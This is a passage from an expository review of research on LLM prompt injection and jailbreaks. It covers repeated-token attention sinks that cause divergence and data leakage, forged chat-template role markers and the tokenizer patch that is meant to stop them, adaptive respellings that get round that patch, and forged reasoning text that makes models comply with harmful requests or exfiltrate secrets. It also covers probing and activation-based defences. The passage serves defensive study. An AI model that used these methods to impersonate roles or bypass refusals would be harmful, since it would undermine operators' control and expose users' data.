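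The proof is less careful in extending the result to many layers. It treats each layer's output at the last position as depending only on that position, although attention also brings in the earlier copies. The first few copies still differ noticeably from a lone token, but their combined weight shrinks as the run grows. The conclusion should therefore hold, though convergence could be somewhat slower than 1/*n*.

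A limit also doesn't show whether the effect appears within the length of a real prompt. Yona and colleagues checked this in LLaMA-2 by comparing the first attention layer's output for a lone token with its output late in a run of that token. For several ordinary words, the two outputs became close well before the run filled the context window.

Dilution may be part of the reason GPT-3.5 ignored Dropbox's instructions, but it can't be the whole reason. With equal scores, the question after the run would lose as much attention as the question before it, yet GPT-3.5 answered the later one. A tendency to give recent tokens more weight would explain the difference. Yona and colleagues couldn't test this in GPT-3.5 because its weights aren't public.

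The theorem also covers only copies of a single token. In a run that alternates between two tokens, attention mixes two different vectors, and the result needn't resemble either one. Dropbox's multi-token sequences would still dilute the instructions before them, but dilution alone would not make the model process the run as a new beginning.

### Similar tokens, without exact repetition

For many tokens in LLaMA-2, a single head in the first attention layer marks the token as first, and different heads handle different groups of tokens. Yona and colleagues found that tokens from the same group can together cause a false marking, even when they aren't identical. These tokens are similar in that the same head handles them, but they needn't look alike or have related meanings.

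The effect can appear in very short inputs. In one example with two different tokens from the same group and no beginning-of-sequence token, the hidden states had sizes of 18.4 and 16.5. In another, the sizes were 19.0 and 14.3. Normally only the first token's hidden state would be this large. The researchers call an input built on this principle a cluster attack.

A filter that looks for repeated tokens or repeated sequences would miss such an input because nothing in it has to repeat. The practical danger is hard to judge, because Yona and colleagues showed that mixed tokens create false sinks but didn't measure how often this makes a model diverge or leak training data. If only some combinations share a head, the grouping may also explain why some two-token sequences worked for Dropbox while the longer words in the 2023 study didn't. This is speculation, since the groups come from LLaMA-2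 and Dropbox tested OpenAI's models.

### A correction inside the model

The neuron that amplifies the mark is needed only at the first token, so Yona and colleagues tried to switch it off everywhere else. Their correction copies the neuron's value at the second token, where the neuron is normally inactive, to every later position in the prompt and to each new token the model writes. The first token keeps its own value, so the useful sink remains.

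This addresses the false sinks directly, without a list of forbidden inputs. It should also stop sinks from mixed tokens, which depend on the same neuron, and the researchers say it does. However, they demonstrate the benefit with sample outputs, including two from LLaMA-1 in which the uncorrected model diverged. They don't report how often models diverged before and after the correction, so its success rate is unknown.

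They did test whether the correction lowered scores on MMLU and four other standard tests: HellaSwag for choosing a sensible continuation, TruthfulQA for avoiding common falsehoods, WinoGrande for working out what a pronoun refers to, and AI2-ARC for school science. The table gives the change in each score after the correction, in percentage points.

| Test | LLaMA-1-7B | LLaMA-2-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
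| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

Yona and colleagues describe these changes as negligible. That is fair for the two LLaMA models, whose scores moved in both directions, although LLaMA-1's fall on TruthfulQA is the largest change in the table. Mistral's scores fell on all five tests, by an average of about 0.7 points, which looks more like a small but real loss of performance. None of the five tests measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so a developer would have to check that separately.

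The correction also doesn't prevent dilution. The instructions before a long run still get a smaller share of attention as the run grows, whatever the amplifying neuron does. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their correction doesn't remove this kind of model's underlying weakness to repeated tokens. A corrected model might stop producing random text but still overlook an instruction at the start of a long prompt.

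### Which models the findings cover

Yona and colleagues found the amplifying neurons in four open-weight models: LLaMA-1-7B, LLaMA-2-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. How the first attention layer marks tokens was specific to LLaMA-2, so the groups of similar tokens may not apply to the other models. Even in LLaMA-2, some words never produced false sinks, however often the researchers repeated them.

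The 2023 paper described the ChatGPT attack as specific to one production model, but later tests showed that divergence was more general than the leak. Nasr, Rando and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models, and all of them diverged, at very different rates, though they rarely produced memorised text. For LLaMA-65B this happened in less than 0.14% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and the researchers traced the memorised text to 23 documents.

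All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates may not hold for the models of late 2026. Llama-3-8B, the newest of the four models in which Yona and colleagues found the neurons, needed runs several times as long as the others before false sinks appeared. Newer models may therefore be harder to disturb, but one model is little evidence of a trend. Larger context windows also leave room for longer runs. Of the GPT-4 versions in Dropbox's early experiments, only the one with the smaller window resisted.

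## Forged role markers and the tokenizer fix

A forged role marker is text that looks like the end of one message and the start of another. An attacker puts it in a web page or an email so that the attacker's instruction seems to come from the user or the developer. Long runs of a repeated token also disrupt a model, but without imitating any speaker.

How well a forged role marker works depends partly on how the server's tokenizer is set to convert text into numbers, which the attacker doesn't control. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gave an example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, where the marker that opens the assistant's reply is reserved token 32001. When he typed out the marker's characters, the tokenizer by default returned 32001, the same number that the chat template inserts, so the model would receive a genuine reserved token. With one setting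 changed, the tokenizer returned six ordinary tokens, and the model would receive only a look-alike marker.

### The weakness OpenAI described in 2023

OpenAI released ChatML (Chat Markup Language) on the same day as the ChatGPT API, according to Rickard (2023), *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*, a post dated 2 March 2023. OpenAI designed ChatML to make the source of each piece of text explicit to the model, and hoped this would help to "mitigate and eventually solve injections", according to a surviving copy of its explanatory note posted by the GitHub user edwardzjl (2023), *openai's chat markup language*.

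In the note, OpenAI also wrote out the same conversation in two ways. The first was a list that kept each reserved token as a separate item, apart from the message text. The second joined markers and messages into a single string, which OpenAI labelled unsafe because a user could type a marker inside a message. OpenAI compared the danger to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form and the database runs them.

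The usual remedy for SQL injection is to send the command and the data separately, so the database never parses the data as commands. OpenAI's list did the same for reserved tokens. Unlike a database, though, a language model may still follow an instruction in text it receives as data.

Researchers soon turned the weakness into attacks. *ChatBug* (2024) pointed out that models have to follow a chat template but users don't. *Virtual Context* (2024) reported that special tokens can make a model mistake a user's text for its own output, and *MetaBreak* (2025) reported that filtering special tokens on hosted services was not enough to stop attacks. *ChatInject* (2025) found that agents, models that call tools and act on the results, obey injected instructions more often when the instructions are formatted with the model's own template.

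These attacks changed the visible text and the tokens together, so their results don't establish which one the model responded to. This matters for patching because an operator can stop typed text from becoming reserved tokens but can't stop text that only looks like them.

### Identical text under two encodings

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. They wrapped an attacker's instruction in forged markers and gave a model the same text in two encodings, one with reserved tokens for the markers and one with ordinary tokens. Only the server's operator can choose the encoding, so the comparison also estimates how much an operator gains by changing the setting. In vLLM, a common program for running open-weight models, the default favours the attacker. The researchers confirmed that it encoded typed markers as reserved tokens in both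 user messages and tool results.

Most of their tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a model working on a user's task reads a simulated tool result that contains an attacker's instruction. The instruction is to call a harmful tool in the "direct harm" cases and to send the user's data to the attacker in the "data stealing" cases. An attack counted as successful if the model's next output called the attacker's tool.

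Encoding a marker as ordinary tokens removes the reserved token, but it also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and that alone might change the model's behaviour. The researchers therefore added a control. They kept the reserved tokens and split ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result into smaller pieces, until the prompt had exactly as many tokens as the version without reserved tokens. Their main measure, the identity gap, compares the two prompts of equal length:

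identity gap = success rate with reserved tokens − success rate with ordinary tokens

On GLM-4.5, for example, the direct-harm attack succeeded in 71.1% of cases with reserved tokens and 11.1% with ordinary ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. The table covers four model families, with 400 cases per row. "Plain words" means the same instruction with role names written in ordinary language and no template markers. Because the rates are rounded, some gaps differ by 0.1 points from what you get by subtracting the rates shown.

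| Model | Attack | Plain words (%) | Ordinary tokens (%) | Reserved tokens (%) | Reserved tokens, equal length (%) | Identity gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.3 | 92.7 | 65.5 |
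| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8 | 39.3 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 84.8 | 83.4 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.5 |

On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, the reserved tokens raised the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 points. Forged markers written in ordinary tokens sometimes made the attack less successful. Llama-3.1 obeyed the instruction less often with these markers than with plain words.

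The extra tokens explain almost none of this, since adding them changed the success rate by at most 1.7 points. The researchers also tried placing the extra splits right beside the markers, in case disruption at that spot was the cause. The gaps on these three families stayed above 40 points wherever they ran this check. They repeated every test three to five times and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. Seven of the eight gaps passed, and the exception was data stealing on Qwen3-8B.

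InjecAgent tests a single step, and an agent that makes one bad call may still fail to complete the attacker's plan. Zhan and colleagues therefore also used AgentDojo, where an agent works through a whole task and an attack counts only if its goal has been reached once the tools have run. Across 409 combinations of user task and attack, using ordinary tokens instead of reserved ones lowered the success rate by 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 on Qwen3-32B. On Llama-3.1, which they tested only on banking tasks, attacks succeeded in only 19.1% of cases even with reserved tokens, and ordinary tokens cut the rate to 6.7%. That 12.4-point drop is much smaller than the 58 points on InjecAgent, but it represents about two-thirds of the successful attacks.

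All of these models have open weights, and the researchers ran them on their own servers. A company that accepts only text through its interface may already reject or re-encode typed markers, so the gaps may not transfer to its models. The tests also measure prompt injection, not how often a user who forges markers gets an answer the model would otherwise refuse.

### Why the encoding mattered so little on Qwen3-8B

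Qwen3-8B responded mainly to the text of the markers. On direct harm, attacks with markers written in ordinary tokens succeeded 55 points more often than attacks with plain words. When Zhan and colleagues changed the case of one letter in each marker, keeping the number of tokens the same, the attack's success rate fell 39 points on Qwen3-8B. On the other models, the same change raised or lowered the rate by less than 10 points.

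The researchers then switched off the reasoning that Qwen3-8B normally writes before it acts. The success rate of direct-harm attacks with ordinary tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while the rate with reserved tokens rose slightly, so the identity gap grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. For data-stealing attacks, the gap grew from almost zero to 26.2 points.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model acts on a reserved token directly, but needs reasoning to work out which role a look-alike text marker is meant to suggest. Reasoning therefore helped the attacker when the markers were ordinary text. The results with reserved tokens support this conclusion. They stayed steady when reasoning was switched off, which shows that the model hadn't just become worse at calling tools.

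Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern more weakly, with the gap growing from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5 the gap moved by only 2 to 4 points, but its success rate with ordinary tokens was already about 12% on direct harm, so it could not fall much further. A small identity gap can therefore mean that a model has another way of recognising the marker, and the size of the gap can change with a setting unrelated to the tokenizer.

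### The learned vector behind a marker

Zhan and colleagues tested whether the attack's success depended on a reserved token's vector, its row in the model's table of learned values. They kept the token sequence unchanged and replaced only the vectors at the forged markers' positions.

On Llama-3.1, the direct-harm attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases with the role markers' original vectors. Success fell to 58.4% when the researchers replaced each vector with the average of the vectors for the ordinary tokens that spell the same marker, but was 96.1% when they used the vector of a different reserved token instead. That token normally serves another purpose in the template, so the model can't have been relying on a vector specific to one role. It seems to treat reserved vectors more generally as a sign that a new part of the conversation has begun.

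Another experiment fits this reading. Switching the role named in the forged turn from system to user changed the identity gap by less than 3 points on Llama-3.1 and Qwen3-8B. On GLM-4.5, however, the direct-harm gap was 25 points smaller with the user role, so the role name can matter too.

Replacing the vectors was less informative on Qwen3-8B. The original vectors gave 84.1%, the averages 76.9% and another reserved token's vector 86.9%. The averages were again lowest, but the differences are small because the reserved tokens contributed little on this model. The evidence that a single learned vector carries a marker's authority therefore comes mostly from Llama-3.1. The researchers didn't run this experiment on GLM-4.5 or Seed-OSS-36B, where the gap was just as large.

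A model could learn this response during instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model. The training data contains reserved markers only where one message really ends and another begins. Zhan and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing three chat models with their base models. Base models don't reliably end their turn, so the researchers couldn't count completed attacks. Instead, they gave both versions the same prompts, stopping just before a tool's name, and compared logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. They measured how much the score of the attacker's tool rose relative to that of the user's tool when the markers were reserved tokens.

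| Model | Preference for reserved markers, base model | After instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

The preference rose in all three pairs, and none of the base models clearly favoured reserved markers. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect but not for its size. Seed-OSS-36B has a smaller preference than Qwen3-8B in this table, although its direct-harm gap was seven times as large. This may be because the researchers began every model's tool call in Qwen's format, which would be unfamiliar to Seed-OSS-36B.

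If this account is right, training a model to respect real message boundaries also makes forged ones more effective, as long as the server converts typed text into reserved tokens. Developers can't easily avoid this by reducing that training, because an agent that ignored its role markers would be hard to direct.

### Two results that seem to disagree

Seven months earlier, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* that the reserved tokens hardly mattered. When they split the markers in successful attacks on Qwen3-8B into single characters, the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. When they also removed the markers' brackets, it fell to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack relies on text shaped roughly like a tag rather than on particular tokens.

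Zhan and colleagues argue that this measure was already at its ceiling. Deng and colleagues had selected cases in which the forged template worked and a plain injection failed. When Zhan and colleagues selected similar cases from their own Qwen3-8B data, the probability was above 99% in every case with reserved tokens, and splitting the markers into characters lowered the average by only 0.14 points. But when they measured complete outputs from the same model, the same kind of split lowered attack success by 54 points. On Llama-3.1, where the probability started at 95.5%, it fell by 40 points.

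Zhan and colleagues' replication isn't exact. Deng and colleagues describe their measure as the probability of the token that opens the tool call. Zhan and colleagues supplied that opening themselves and measured which tool the model named next. The model therefore couldn't decline to call a tool, so their measure can miss injections that fail that way. The forged text also differed, because Deng and colleagues had optimised theirs. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, a different forged block succeeded on Qwen3-8B equally often under either encoding, in about 94% of cases.

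The ceiling is still the best available explanation. We can't tell from a figure of 100.00% whether the reserved tokens were adding anything. Deng and colleagues also measured the model's attention to the attacker's text, which fell from 10.82 to 6.22 on their scale even though the probability barely moved, and this suggests that splitting did have an effect. Their experiment does show that a forged template can work without reserved tokens on Qwen3-8B, which agrees with the other group's results for that model.

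The results in *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) have a similar ceiling. The paper tested five open-weight models by hiding an instruction in text they were supposed to classify or answer questions about. The instruction told the model to output a certain code, and an attack succeeded if the code appeared. Attacks succeeded 62.4% of the time with no marker before the instruction, 92.8% with forged markers in ordinary tokens, and 99.9% with markers in reserved tokens. By this count, the markers' appearance added 30.4 points and the reserved tokens only 7.1. But reserved tokens could have added at most 7.2 points, because ordinary tokens had already reached 92.8%.

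Yang and colleagues added a short defensive instruction to the system message, telling the model to treat the user's text as data and ignore any instructions in it. On two models, this stopped nearly all the plain injections but almost none of the forged turns that used reserved tokens.

| Model, with the defensive instruction | No marker (%) | Markers in ordinary tokens (%) | Markers in reserved tokens (%) |
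| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |

This also reconciles the two groups' figures for Llama-3.1. Yang and colleagues found that reserved tokens added 48 points on that model with the defensive instruction but only 0.3 without it, because ordinary tokens then already succeeded 99.7% of the time.

This pattern didn't hold on the other three models. The same instruction stopped most attacks of every kind on Gemma-4-31B and almost none on GPT-OSS-20B. On Qwen3.8-27B, forged user turns succeeded at similar rates under both encodings. An operator therefore can't judge the tokenizer fix from an average over models, or from tests on a system with no other defence.

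### What the tokenizer option covers

The standard patch is the setting that Willison changed, a Hugging Face option called split_special_tokens that encodes the text of a special token as ordinary tokens. Willison dates it to August 2023, and it is off by default. He suggested that developers might do better to use the library's chat template function, which he thought should handle typed markers correctly, though he wanted confirmation. Yang and colleagues' audit of 256 popular chat tokenizers suggests that it doesn't. All of them turned a typed marker into a reserved token by default, and 99.6% also did so through the template function.

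With the option on, 56.6% of the 256 were still open to forgery. The option applies only to tokens that a model's configuration declares "special", and many configurations leave out the tokens that enclose tool calls, tool results or reasoning. These tokens also have their own numbers and mark structure, but the option leaves them unchanged.

Zhan and colleagues found the same flaw in a separate count. The 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face shared 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of these, covering 255 of the models, the option left intact at least one such tool-protocol token that an attacker could insert. Both groups drew on the most popular models, so their samples probably overlap, but they used different tests and arrived at similar proportions. Exposure also varies by developer. Yang and colleagues found that 84.7% of Qwen tokenizers were still forgeable with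 the option on, but none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI were.

Developers can have a practical reason for not labelling these tokens "special". Software often removes special tokens when it turns a model's output back into text. The report on *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, explains that its developers deliberately left the label off the two markers around the model's reasoning. The markers then stay in the output, where other programs can use them to find where the reasoning starts and ends. However, the same label also controls a defence against forged markers.

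The option doesn't cover tool-protocol tokens, which matters most for agents because they read text from strangers in tool results. Zhan and colleagues built a forged block entirely from these tokens. Using reserved tokens raised its success rate by 9.4 to 19.9 percentage points on the four models they tested this way. The block succeeded 18 to 51 points less often than a forged system message, so the channel the option leaves open is less dangerous than the one it closes. Yang and colleagues saw a larger effect from reserved tokens on Qwen3.8-27B. With their defensive instruction in place, a forged tool result succeeded 53.4% of the time with reserved tokens and 0.7% with ordinary ones.

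### A tokenizer that can't produce the tokens

Both groups built a more complete fix in much the same way. A normal tokenizer first looks for the written forms of reserved tokens in a table, then splits the remaining text into ordinary tokens. Both groups made a copy of the tokenizer without the entries in that table. The server uses the copy for untrusted text and inserts the template's own reserved tokens directly as numeric IDs. An attacker's text then can't become a reserved token, however the configuration labels that token.

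The server has to tokenize trusted and untrusted text separately before joining them. If it joins them into one string first, the normal tokenizer will convert typed markers into real role markers. The fix also doesn't work if the operator can't tell which parts of a prompt came from outside.

The fix has almost no effect on ordinary text. When Zhan and colleagues encoded 545 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, the fix changed no tokens. In a test of 57 user tasks, the model completed 69.0% with the fix and 64.9% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more, so it doesn't rule out a modest loss.

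A simpler defence is to delete anything that looks like a marker, but this damages text where markers legitimately appear, such as programming documentation or server logs. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, count or rewrite the markers in a passage. Accuracy was 2.2% after deletion, 8.5% with no defence and 59.9% with the modified tokenizer. Accuracy with no defence was low partly because a model ends its own message when it copies a genuine end-of-message token.

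The modified tokenizer can also help an attacker. When Yang and colleagues forged a system message inside a user's text, average attack success rose from 46.9% with reserved tokens to 68.0% with ordinary ones, and from 25.7% to 90.9% on Llama-3.1. They explain that with ordinary tokens, the forged text stays inside the message the model is answering. Zhan and colleagues found the reverse on Llama-3.1 when the forged system message was in a tool result, so the effect of the fix depends on both the model and where the attacker's text enters.

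### Testing the patch against an attacker who adapts

The identity gap compares two encodings of the same forged text. Once an operator installs the patch, an attacker has no reason to keep using that text. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that an attacker can still write sequences that resemble special tokens, even where only the template can insert the real ones.

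Zhan and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. They first tried six alternative spellings of the markers, chosen in advance, and then searched for better ones. They ran the final comparison on cases not used in the search. The table gives the attacker's best success rate on direct harm at each stage.

| Model | No patch (%) | Patch, six fixed respellings (%) | Patch, after a search (%) | Apparent gain (points) | Gain after the search (points) |
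| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.0 | 52.8 | 92.2 | 45.2 | 5.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 72.0 | 26.3 | 70.4 | 45.7 | 1.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8 | 33.0 | 72.6 | 51.8 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.7 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 10.8 | 4.5 |

On Llama-3.1, the patch looks most effective when the attacker leaves the original text unchanged, with the success rate falling from 98.2% to 39.7%. Against the six respellings, the gain is 45.2 points (98.0 − 52.8), but after the search it is 5.8 points (98.0 − 92.2), about an eighth as much. The patch worked as designed throughout, and none of the respellings contained a reserved token, but the model gave them nearly the same authority as the reserved tokens.

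These are again single-step tests on open-weight models, so they don't show how a patched agent would hold up over a whole task. The search also took effort that a casual attacker wouldn't make, and the patch stops someone who only copies a published template. An operator who reported only that result on Llama-3.1 would overstate the protection against a determined attacker about tenfold.

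## How models judge who is speaking

Llama-3.1 obeyed some respelled markers almost as often as genuine reserved tokens, so it must have other ways of working out where text comes from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that the main one is how the text sounds. On their account, a command hidden in a web page succeeds because it reads like something a user would write, even though the chat template labels it as tool output. They call it role confusion when untrusted text gains the authority of a role by imitating it.

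Earlier studies had found that models often behave the same way when an instruction moves from one role to another, but the reason can't be determined from behaviour alone. A model that follows an instruction in a web page may have misidentified the page's text as the user's, or it may have correctly identified the text as tool output and followed the instruction anyway. Ye and colleagues examined the models' internal activations to distinguish between these explanations.

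### Reading roles from activations

They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations, to identify a token's role from its hidden state. Label and style normally go together. Text under a user label tends to consist of questions and requests, while text under a reasoning label reads like analysis. A probe trained on real conversations could therefore learn to detect the style instead of the label.

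Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of ordinary web text and placing each one under five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. All five versions had the same words, so only the label could distinguish them. The researchers left out the hidden states of the label tokens themselves and added filler text so that position gave nothing away. For each role *r*, the probe learned a list of weights *w*ᵣ and a constant *b*ᵣ, which convert a hidden state *h* into a probability:

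P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

The sum runs over all the roles, so the probabilities add up to 1. A token's reasoning score is its probability for the reasoning role (the paper's "CoTness", after chain of thought), and its user score is its probability for the user role ("Userness"). The researchers accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

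### One conversation under three sets of labels

The main demonstration uses a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes, including the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. With the correct labels, the reasoning had an average reasoning score of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the assistant's answers. When Ye and colleagues removed all the labels, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under a user label, the reasoning scored 85%, and its user score was only 2%.

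Although the probe had learned only from labels, it identified the model's reasoning even when the label was missing or wrong. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same thing, and that style outweighs the label when the two conflict.

They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and tested them on four open-weight models, first under the correct user label and then under a tool label. The tool label reproduces the situation an agent faces when a web page contains text written like a user's request.

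| Model | User score, user label (%) | User score, tool label (%) | Tool score, user label (%) | Tool score, tool label (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 5.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 4.1 | 19.5 |

The tool label lowered the user score of user-style text by only 3 to 12 points. The score would have been near zero if the label determined which role the model perceived. The label had even less effect on text in the assistant's style, which had assistant scores of 85% to 98% under the tool label.

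Position, like style, is a cue that competes with the label. In gpt-oss-20b, the system score depended mainly on position. Unlabelled text at the start of the input scored close to 100%, while a correctly labelled system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

### Probe scores and successful attacks

In Ye and colleagues' main attack, a user's message or a web page includes forged text that imitates the model's reasoning. On 313 harmful requests, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on average across six OpenAI models, which complied with at most 4% without it. The forged text worked about as well with absurd justifications (60%) as with plausible ones (63%), so the models don't seem to have weighed the argument.

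To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had another language model reword each forgery while keeping its argument. Success fell from 61% to 10%. They also changed one feature of the style at a time:

| Change to the forged text | Reasoning score (%) | Attack success (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 79 | 61 |
| Replace the most characteristic two-word phrase | 65 | 42 |
| Replace the five most characteristic phrases | 60 | 42 |
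| Replace first-person plural pronouns | 75 | 58 |
| Turn clipped fragments into standard prose | 42 | 26 |
| Reword everything | 20 | 10 |

The two columns broadly fall together, as role confusion predicts. Some caution is needed with the success rates, because the paper attributes this breakdown to gpt-oss-20b but elsewhere reports a rate above 80% for that model. The 61% figure here matches the average over all six models.

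Across 626 attempts, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. Half of these attempts used the original forgeries and half the reworded ones, so some of this rise reflects the difference between those two sets.

The agent experiment gives better evidence because the command never changed. Gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send out a file of secrets. Ye and colleagues put the command in 212 frames. Some contained a plain statement of who had written it, others contained message headers from other models' formats, and 30 controls had no sign of a role. The researchers then measured the user score only on the command's text, not the frame's. Over 1,000 trials, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest.

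A frame's user score was strongly associated with success in a logistic regression that controlled for the role the frame claimed (coefficient 6.01). The control matters because frames that named the user made up only 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score, so the score might have reflected only the claimed role. For frames that claimed to be the assistant, the fitted chance of success is about 17% at a user score of 10% and 70% at a score of 50%.

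### Perceiving a role or remembering an attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could resist a command in a web page. With role perception, the model identifies the text as tool output and so doesn't obey it, however the attacker phrases it. With attack memorisation, the model recognises the command as similar to attacks in its training, such as requests to upload a secrets file. Either can make the model refuse the attacks in a familiar test, but only role perception should protect it against unfamiliar ones.

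The paper concludes that current models rely on memorisation. Ordinary injections succeeded at most 2% of the time on five of the six models, but adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% across all six. The paper also cites earlier work in which human attackers broke models that had near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

Training a model on a published attack should stop that attack and close copies, but attacks phrased differently should keep working as long as the model infers roles from cues that an attacker can write. Ye and colleagues expect models to learn to flag the attack in their paper too, and they call this kind of defence "perpetual whack-a-mole".

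Memorisation also causes false positives. A model that learns to distrust text resembling its reasoning must also distrust its real reasoning, since it can't tell the two apart. Similarly, a model that treats every upload as suspicious will sometimes refuse one the user wants.

The same probes can test this prediction. If a patch lowers attack success but the injected text still gets a high user score, the model has probably learned to reject the attack but still misidentifies who is speaking. If the user score also falls, including for new phrasings, the patch has changed something more general.

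The distinction leaves out a third possibility, that a model could check whether an action helps with the user's task. Sending a secrets file doesn't help summarise a web page, whoever requests it, so a model could use this test against attacks it has never seen, even if it doesn't track roles correctly. We can't tell from low success rates for ordinary injections whether the models remembered the pattern or applied a test like this.

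### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

The probe results show that style and label both change the hidden state along a direction that the probe measures. The model may also use other directions, so these results don't establish the paper's strongest claim, that style and label are one signal to the model.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. A user label adds (1, 0) to it, and user-like style adds (1, 1). A probe trained on neutral text, where only the label varies, will learn to read the first number. It will give the same score to labelled text and to text that merely sounds like a user's. But if a later part of the model subtracts the second number from the first, it gets 1 for the label and 0 for the style, so it can respond to the label alone. Ye and colleagues acknowledge something similar in a footnote, describing the two representations as the same only "up to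 overlapping linear projections".

The researchers found that a tool label raised the tool score of user-style text by 6 to 15 points. They describe labels as weak offsets to a dominant style, but a small change in a probe's score could still have a large effect on behaviour if later layers amplify it.

Behavioural tests confirm that role labels affect how models behave. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) changed only the role label on a passage, which affected how readily models explicitly flagged an error in it.

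The rewording experiment is an intervention, so it shows that wording affects attack success. But rewording changes many things at once, and the probe's score could fall alongside attack success without causing the drop. A more direct test would keep the text fixed, shift the model's hidden states for that text towards or away from the user role, and measure whether attack success changes.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI also call for causal interventions. They adapted the role probes to measure how much injected text resembled system text in two other open-weight models. They used AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the AUROC was 0.822 for attacks that succeeded and 0.631 for those that failed; on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, it was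 0.802 and 0.757.

This supports the link between role scores and success outside the original experiments, although the difference on Gemma is small. Gupta and Tembey warn that it may partly reflect differences in wording, length or type of attack. A measure of how much the model's attention shifted to the untrusted text ranked successful attacks even higher, at 0.949 and 0.887, so role confusion isn't the only internal change that accompanies a successful injection.

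### Refusals anchored in the template

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) changed activations directly and found that refusals depend heavily on what they call the template region, the fixed tokens between the end of the user's request and the first word of the model's reply. These tokens are the same for every request, but each can draw on everything before it. Their hidden states can therefore carry a summary of what the user asked, unlike those of template tokens that come before the request.

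Leong and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in tokens. At the last position before the reply, many attention heads gave more attention to the template region and less to the request itself when the request was harmful. Attention weights don't prove that the model uses the information, so the researchers also used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request, replaced some of its activations with those from a harmless request, and measured the result:

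effect = P(comply with harmful request, activations replaced) − P(comply with harmful request)

Replacing activations in the template region increased compliance much more than replacing them in the request. In another test, changing only the template region while the model answered made it comply with harmful requests whose wording was unchanged. Leong and colleagues conclude that models take a shortcut by deciding whether to refuse based on the summary in the template region. Common jailbreaks disrupted the signs of harmfulness that probes could detect there.

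This is causal evidence, but some of the effect may come from the last template token's position rather than from the template. The model computes the first word of its reply at that position, so a change there late in the network will change the answer whatever the token is. The six models were also small, with between 2 and 9 billion weights, and date from 2023 and 2024.

Leong and colleagues used the finding to build a defence. Probes that detected harmful requests in the template region also detected harmful content in the reply as the model wrote it. When they did, the researchers adjusted the activations to restore the refusal, which significantly reduced attack success. The model could then refuse partway through an answer instead of relying on a decision made before the first word.

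### Style, reserved tokens or a mixture

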